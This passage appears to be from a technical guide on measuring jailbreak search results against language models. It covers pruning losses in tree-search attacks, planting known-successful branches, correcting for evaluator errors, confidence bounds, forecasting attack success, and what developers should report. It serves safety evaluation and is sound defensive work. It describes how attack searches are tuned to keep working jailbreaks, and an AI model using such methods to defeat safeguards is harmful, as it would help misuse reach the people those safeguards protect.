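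A two-sided sign test needs at least six goals on which the searches differ, all favouring the wider search, to reach p < 0.05. Pairing results by goal still makes good use of small samples. In Jao and Lampinen's experiment, the intervals for ranked and random selection overlapped when calculated separately, but every ranking method beat random selection on at least 14 of the 18 behaviours. Jao and Lampinen used the same scenarios for each method, though they don't report reusing the auditor's messages.

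Comparing runs at the same depth shows what the narrower cut lost, but judging whether the cut was worthwhile requires comparing runs that use the same compute. When Ma and colleagues removed pruning from their reasoning search but kept the limit of 16 model calls, accuracy on the MATH problems fell from 92.8% to 88.2%. So pruning can improve the overall result even when it discards some good branches.

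For small trees, a tester can avoid reruns. A complete tree with a branching factor of 3 and a depth of 5 takes 363 target queries, slightly more than one failed TAP search. If the search continues past its first success, the tester can apply any width or pruning rule to the stored scores afterwards. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* applied a pruning rule afterwards to six completed answers per question, keeping two based on their first 80 tokens. Accuracy was 45.6%, compared with 43.9% for random pruning. In jailbreak search, a tester who runs only five rounds can't measure losses that would appear only in later ones.

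### Planting branches known to succeed

The third measurement tests the cut with branches whose potential is already known:

1. Take successful attacks from earlier searches on the same target and trace each one back to its ancestor in, say, round four.
2. Continue each ancestor several times and keep those that succeed often, such as at least half the time.
3. In a new search for the same goal, replace one randomly chosen round-four candidate with the ancestor.
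4. Collect a new reply and a new score, make the cut, and record whether the planted branch survives.

The new score is essential because the ancestor's old score helped it survive an earlier cut and is probably too high. If 31 of 50 planted branches survive, the survival rate is 62% (95% interval 47% to 75%), clearly better than the 25% expected from a random cut. Once the tester has the branches, each trial adds only one target reply and one score to a search.

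*PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on a puzzle that asks for the shortest route through 50 points, where the best next step was known. Each candidate's score was an average of 16 scores. At decision points the paper calls "conflict frontiers", pruning to the top four candidates removed the best step 64.4% of the time, and pruning to the top six removed it 39.1% of the time. The name suggests these decisions were unusually difficult, so the rates may not be typical. Losing the best step is also less serious than losing every step that leads to a solution, which is the loss that matters in a jailbreak search.

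Qian and colleagues then use known solutions to set a safer cutoff. They measure how far useful candidates score below the leader on practice tasks, and set a margin based on those gaps. Later searches drop only candidates that trail the leader by more than this margin. In one of their examples, three candidates score 82, 80 and 76, and only the last leads to a solution. Keeping the top two would lose that solution, but a six-point margin would keep it. A tester could set a margin for jailbreak search by recording the gaps of planted branches. The formal guarantee applies only to searches run under the original rule, because a new rule changes which candidates appear later.

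Testing with planted branches probably underestimates how many working attacks pruning loses. The planted branches come from attacks that earlier searches found, so few of them will score badly at first and succeed late. Adding any successes from the random continuations would make the set more representative.

### Evaluator errors in the audit

All three measurements depend on the evaluator recognising working attacks. FAR.AI found that its own evaluator missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks. If the evaluator in the worked example missed the same share at random, the upper limit would rise from 1.4% to 1.8% per branch, or from about three lost branches per goal to about four.

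False alarms can distort the estimate more, because the weighting multiplies them. Continuing 216 branches under the rule that uses the least compute produces about 3,600 replies. If the evaluator wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will report three or four false successes, each weighted as 20 lost branches. Reading every flagged reply is therefore worthwhile, preferably without knowing which branches had been dropped.

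If people read only the replies that the evaluator flagged as successful, they don't count the successes it missed, and those misses may not be random. An evaluator that dropped a branch because it scores a certain style of answer too low may also fail to flag that branch's eventual success. People therefore need to label a random sample of the replies the evaluator rejected, including those the dropped branches received before they were pruned. Some of those branches may already have been working attacks, and finding them takes no further queries to the target.

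## What a search result says about the worst case

A search reports an attack only if the attacker proposes one, the search keeps the branch that leads to it, and the evaluator recognises it. For a goal that some prompt could break, the chance of a report is therefore

P(reported) = P(proposed) × P(kept) × P(recognised)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. With values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, the product is 0.43. Such a search could report a 43% attack success rate on a test set where every goal is breakable.

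False discards cause the largest loss in this example. The search would report 72% without false discards, compared with 54% if only the attacker were perfect and 48% if only the evaluator were perfect. Continuing dropped branches helps to estimate P(kept), and labelled replies help to estimate P(recognised). P(proposed) is the hardest to measure because nobody knows how many attacks the attacker did not propose.

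Repeating the search helps if it missed the attacks by chance. Three independent runs would then break about 82% of the goals, since 1 − (1 − 0.432)³ ≈ 0.82. But suppose the attacker never produces a working prompt for a fifth of the goals and always produces one for the rest, though the search may still miss it. A single run would still break 43% of the goals, but three runs would break only 72%, and no number of runs could break more than 80%. A different attacker would then be more useful than another run.

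### Three claims and the evidence for them

A tester might want to claim that

- a working attack exists,
- this search method rarely succeeds at this budget, or
- no attack exists.

One confirmed reply is enough to show that an attack exists. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises many comparisons of attack success rates but exempts red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour.

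To confirm an attack, the tester should save the exact prompt and settings, have a person read the reply, and then collect perhaps 20 fresh replies to the same prompt to estimate how often it works. If six of the 20 work, the 95% interval for the prompt's success rate is 12% to 54%. If none works, a confirmed original reply still counts, because a prompt that works 10% of the time will fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time.

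A separate evaluator should score the fresh replies, since a long search tends to find replies that its own evaluator misjudges, but the second evaluator may make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked at replies that all but one of its evaluators had misjudged, and in one case the remaining evaluator was right only 17% of the time. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged replies per goal. People confirmed 22% of the flagged replies in that audit. At that precision, a tester would need 13 flagged replies for a 95% chance that at least one was real, even if the errors were independent. Reading the replies is usually easier than collecting that many.

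The goal itself must also be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests about political activities from a published test set and found that answering only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

A claim about how often the method succeeds requires a correction for evaluator errors. If α is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the evaluator flags and f the share of failures that it flags, the expected reported rate is

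R = t·α + f·(1 − α)

so α = (R − f)/(t − f). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that are both truly jailbroken half the time. The evaluator is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. Those figures imply that it flags 90% of successes and 30% of failures on the first target, and 76% and 16% on the second. A tester therefore needs both error rates for each target, and overall accuracy isn't enough.

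The simpler correction described earlier multiplies the reported rate by the evaluator's precision, so at 80% precision, 43% becomes 34%. This removes false successes but doesn't add back real successes that the evaluator missed. False alarms accumulate when a search collects many replies per goal, so t, f and the precision must then describe the result of the whole search.

### Zero successes and the rule of three

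The zero-success calculation used earlier has a simple approximation called the rule of three. If n independent tries all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to safety tests. If a model answers none of 520 test prompts harmfully, the upper limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

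The rule of three requires independent trials with the same chance of success. Queries in a tree search don't meet this requirement, because the attacker reads earlier replies before it writes the next prompt, and the score cut determines which prompts it can revise. An upper limit of 0.9% on the chance of success would wrongly treat 340 failed queries as independent trials. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, so an evaluator should count the whole search as one trial. To get another, the evaluator has to start again with a new seed and no shared history.

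| Failed runs on one goal | 95% upper limit on success per run | Target queries, at 340 per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 340 |
| 3 | 63% | 1,020 |
| 10 | 26% | 3,400 |
| 59 | 5% | 20,060 |
| 299 | 1% | 101,660 |

The 340 failures make it unlikely that every prompt in the search had at least a 0.9% chance of working. But another run would produce different prompts, and some of those might be much more likely to work.

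Running many goals once each takes less compute than running one goal many times, but it estimates the average chance of success across goals rather than the chance for a particular goal. If 50 goals drawn at random from a larger set all fail, the upper limit on the average chance that one run breaks a goal from that set is 5.8%. A single goal in the set could still be easy to break.

### Stopping while the results come in

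An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the tester fixed the number of tries in advance. Testers often watch the results and stop when the answer looks clear. If a tester calculates the interval at ten equally spaced points during the test, at least one of the ten intervals will miss the true rate about 19% of the time.

A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It gives an interval after every result, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the true rate. The tester can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. One simple version for k successes in n tries keeps every rate p that satisfies

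P(exactly k successes in n tries, given p) ≥ 0.05/(n + 1)

The 1/(n + 1) is the chance of k successes in n trials if all rates from 0 to 1 start out equally likely. Dividing it by the chance of k successes at the true rate gives a ratio that starts at 1 and on average neither rises nor falls. By Ville's inequality, this ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever going above 20. The rule excludes a rate only when its ratio is above 20, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true rate.

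After three successes in 100 tries, the confidence sequence runs from 0.2% to 13%, compared with 0.6% to 8.5% for an ordinary interval. It is wider because it must stay valid whenever the tester decides to stop. If the count stays at zero, the tester can watch the results and still use the rule of three. That rule gives a false limit only if the first success takes unusually long to arrive, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

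*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another formula, in which the interval extends

√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / 2n)

on either side of the observed rate, where δ is the error limit. That is 17 percentage points after 100 tries, which is too wide to be useful for rare successes. The published formula is also slightly too narrow to hold at every sample size. The average of a fair coin's tosses would eventually leave the interval, though probably not within a few thousand tosses.

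Confidence sequences can also use human labels to correct an automated evaluator's scores. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) splits the true average into the evaluator's average score and the average difference between human labels and that score. If the evaluator's average is 43% and a random sample of human labels shows that its scores are six points too high on average, the estimate is 37%. Each part has its own confidence sequence, and every item needs a known chance of human review. Neither method makes the queries inside a tree search independent, so the tester still has to count whole runs rather than individual queries.

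### How much a failed search should change our minds

No number of failed searches can prove that no attack exists, but some failures are stronger evidence than others. Kaur measures the strength of a failed search by

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

where q₁ is the chance that the search succeeds against an unsafe target and q₀ is the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Multiplying the odds that the target is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the failure.

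In Kaur's illustration, a failed campaign with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 divides those odds by nine. With q₀ = 0.85, even five failed campaigns divide them by only 7.6, because the method succeeds almost as often against acceptable targets. A failure can therefore be weak evidence even when the method has a high attack success rate.

We can apply this to the search at the start of the section, assuming a 50% chance that the goal is breakable. If people check every reported success, the search never succeeds on an unbreakable goal, so q₀ is zero. With q₁ at 0.43, one failed run lowers the chance that the goal is breakable to 36%, and three lower it to 15%. If the attacker never finds a working prompt for a fifth of breakable goals, three failed runs lower the chance only to 22%, and no number of failures lowers it below 17%.

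To estimate q₁, a tester needs a positive control, a test on a target with a known weakness. For jailbreak search, the tester could run the search on goals that known attacks can achieve, without giving it those attacks. Kaur observes that developers often build suitable reference models but rarely report how often their tests succeed on them. The estimate may be too high if the known attacks are easier to find than the unknown ones, or if the real target behaves differently because it detects the test.

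A large test can miss a rare weakness even when the tries are independent. A model that answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on a 520-prompt test. A perfect score also puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for the kind of prompt in the test. An attacker can choose another kind, so a claim about the worst case has to include which attacks it covers and how much effort went into them.

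### Forecasting a longer run of independent tries

Feng and colleagues' Best-of-N forecast, described earlier, fits a beta distribution with parameters α and β to the goals' chances of success per try. (This α isn't the success rate in the correction above.) If θ is a goal's chance per try, the share of goals that survive N tries is the average of (1 − θ)^N, so for large N the attack success rate is approximately

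S(N) ≈ 1 − Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function. A small α means that many goals have a success chance close to zero, so the last goals take a very long time to break. In practice, the forecast usually starts from the success rate already measured after n tries:

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^α

Solving this for N gives Budget@τ, the number of tries per goal needed to reach a success rate τ:

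N = n · ((1 − S(n))/(1 − τ))^(1/α)

Suppose 60% of goals break within 100 tries. If α is 0.4, the forecast is 84% after 1,000 tries, and reaching 95% takes about 18,000. If α is 0.8, the forecast is 94%, and reaching 95% takes only about 1,350. (Feng and colleagues write in one place that a larger α means a larger budget, but their formula gives the opposite.)

They tested the method on 159 HarmBench goals with three attacks, two targets and two evaluators, and ran 10,000 tries per goal to get the true values. Nine of their 12 forecasts for 1,000 tries were too low, the worst by six points. The baseline's errors were much larger because it uses each goal's observed success rate, so it treats any goal with no successes in 100 tries as impossible to achieve.

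The beta distribution passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 cases. The published test of Budget@95% has only three cases:

| Attack and target | Tries actually needed | Forecast from 200 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text changes, Llama 3.1 8B | 484 | 466 |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | 320 | 382 |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 223 | 197 |

All of these forecasts extend less than 2.5 times beyond the data. The "true" values also come from automated evaluators. For text changes on Llama 3.1 8B, one evaluator counted successes on 97.6% of goals and the other on 88.0%, a difference larger than any of the forecast errors.

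The bigger problem for worst-case claims is that the beta distribution gives every goal a nonzero chance of success, so the model predicts that every goal will eventually break. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of goals is unbreakable, but a short run gives a poor estimate of π. A goal that breaks on average once in 10,000 tries has a 99% chance of showing no successes in 100 tries, so it usually looks the same as an unbreakable goal.

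### Forecasting the strongest prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how dangerous the best prompt in a large collection will be. They define a prompt's elicitation probability p as the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Drawing on extreme value theory, they assume that for large n

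−ln Q(n) = c · n^(−s)

and fit the constants c and s to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test. If the best prompt in 100 works 0.01% of the time and the best in 1,000 works 0.1% of the time, the formula predicts about 0.56% for the best in 10,000 and 2.1% for the best in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues also calculate the chance of at least one harmful reply when a user sends each of n prompts once:

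1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

If each of 100,000 prompts works once in 50,000 tries, this chance is 86%, although no single prompt is a reliable jailbreak.

The main test used 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. The method used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the best result among 10,000 to 90,000. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline.

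Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings. In a smaller test with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of only 1.5. Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to decide whether to use a fixed amount of compute for many prompts from an attacker that needs little compute per prompt or fewer prompts from one that needs more. Decisions based on the forecasts were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice.

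### Why these formulas don't fit a pruned tree

Jones and colleagues' method, like the Best-of-N forecast, assumes independent draws from one distribution. Tree search violates this assumption. The prompts in round eight differ systematically from those in round one, and applying the formulas would count closely related prompts as separate evidence.

A curve fitted to the first few rounds could also be wrong in either direction. Later rounds will do better than the forecast if revisions improve the prompts, and worse if the search has dropped its only promising branch.

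The beta model can still apply if each try is a complete search from a fresh start with the same settings. The tester would run several searches per goal, count the successes, and forecast the result of more runs. In two cases, Feng and colleagues used ten tries per goal to predict the success rate after 50 tries, with errors below two percentage points. But ten failed TAP searches on each of 50 goals would take up to 170,000 target queries. The forecast would also apply only to further runs of the same search, not to a wider search or a better attacker.

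### Success at least once and success every time

A success rate also depends on how many tries the attack gets and how many of them must work. If a prompt works with probability p on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that it works every time is p^k. The table compares two hypothetical targets that look equally safe after one try.

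| Target | One try | At least once in ten | All ten tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% of goals always break, the rest never do | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Every goal breaks 40% of the time | 40% | 99% | 0.01% |

For most misuse, the relevant measure is whether an attack succeeds at least once, because an attacker can try again. Whether it succeeds every time matters more if the attacker gets only one chance or can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

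Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that set one attack's success over many tries against another's success on a single try. The reported rates were 89% and 31%, but the first attack had 392 replies per goal and the second had one. They also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study reached 88% with about 50 tries, although the two studies used different evaluators. A new attack should therefore have to beat simple repetition with the same number of tries.

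*The Great Pretender*, by Monteuuis and colleagues, counts an attack as successful only if all k verdicts are harmful. This rule is meant to capture success every time, and its expected success rate is the average of p^k over goals. As noted earlier, however, requiring ten harmful verdicts made no difference when the evaluator ran at temperature 0, even though the target ran at a higher temperature. If each check had used a new reply from the target, the rate should still have dropped somewhat, so the experiment apparently measured how consistently the evaluator judged the same reply rather than how reliably the attacks work.

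The same study also applied the stricter rule during the search, accepting a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts instead of one. This raised the share of prompts that later passed ten checks by 12 to 30 percentage points. The rule helps if the tester wants reliable attacks, but it would discard real successes if the tester wants any attack that works.

### Reading a developer's result

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that the company had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". That sentence doesn't give the number of attempts or hours, so a reader can't tell from it alone how extensive the testing was.

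Anthropic was more specific about the earlier Claude Fable 5, reporting that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak. If every hour were an independent try with the same chance of success, the rule of three would put that chance at no more than 0.3% per hour, or one success in about 330 hours on average. But testers learn as they go, so later hours may be much more likely to produce a jailbreak than early ones.

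Counting testers would be better. If 20 hypothetical testers had each worked independently for 50 hours and failed, the chance that a similar person succeeds in 50 hours would have an upper limit of 14%, so as many as 14 of 100 such attackers might succeed. The result supports a claim that universal jailbreaks were hard for people like the testers to find within that time. It doesn't cover attacks that work on only one request, or attackers with much more time. Anthropic described breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

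SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. A published definition of success, with a way to check claims against it, would make such disputes easier to settle.

FAR.AI's $14,000 lower bound for the same model is easier to use because it is a cost. But an attacker who read the replies personally would have noticed some of the jailbreaks that FAR.AI's evaluator missed.

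### What to report beside a success rate

Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful results and tests. Even exact counts can be unclear. The Claude 2 model card reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but Anthropic sampled five replies per prompt. The card doesn't give the number of harmful replies among all 1,640, which would be closer to what users encounter.

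Monteuuis and colleagues ask for at least the number of successes a search requires before it accepts a prompt, the number of later checks, and the evaluator's temperature. They consider the target's temperature optional, but it changed some of their rates by up to 18 points, so it seems worth including. A tree search needs more:

| Figure to report | What it helps a reader judge |
| --- | --- |
| Number of goals, how the tester chose them, and number broken | The confidence interval and which goals it covers |
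| Independent runs per goal, with results after each | Whether the search misses attacks by chance or every time |
| Branching factor, width, depth, filter, stopping rule and software version | Which search produced the result |
| Calls to the attacker, target and evaluator, including failed runs | How much compute the result took |
| Candidates removed at each pruning step, with an estimate of false discards | How many working attacks pruning may have lost |
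| Evaluator's misses and false alarms on labelled replies from this target | How far the reported rate may be from the true one |
| Success rate on goals with a known attack | How much a failed search means |
| Share of fresh replies on which each successful prompt works again | Whether an attack works once or reliably |
| Temperatures of the target and the evaluator | How much the replies and scores vary by chance |

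Testers should also keep every prompt, reply and score. Chouldechova and colleagues often couldn't correct a flawed comparison afterwards without detailed logs, and had to run new experiments.
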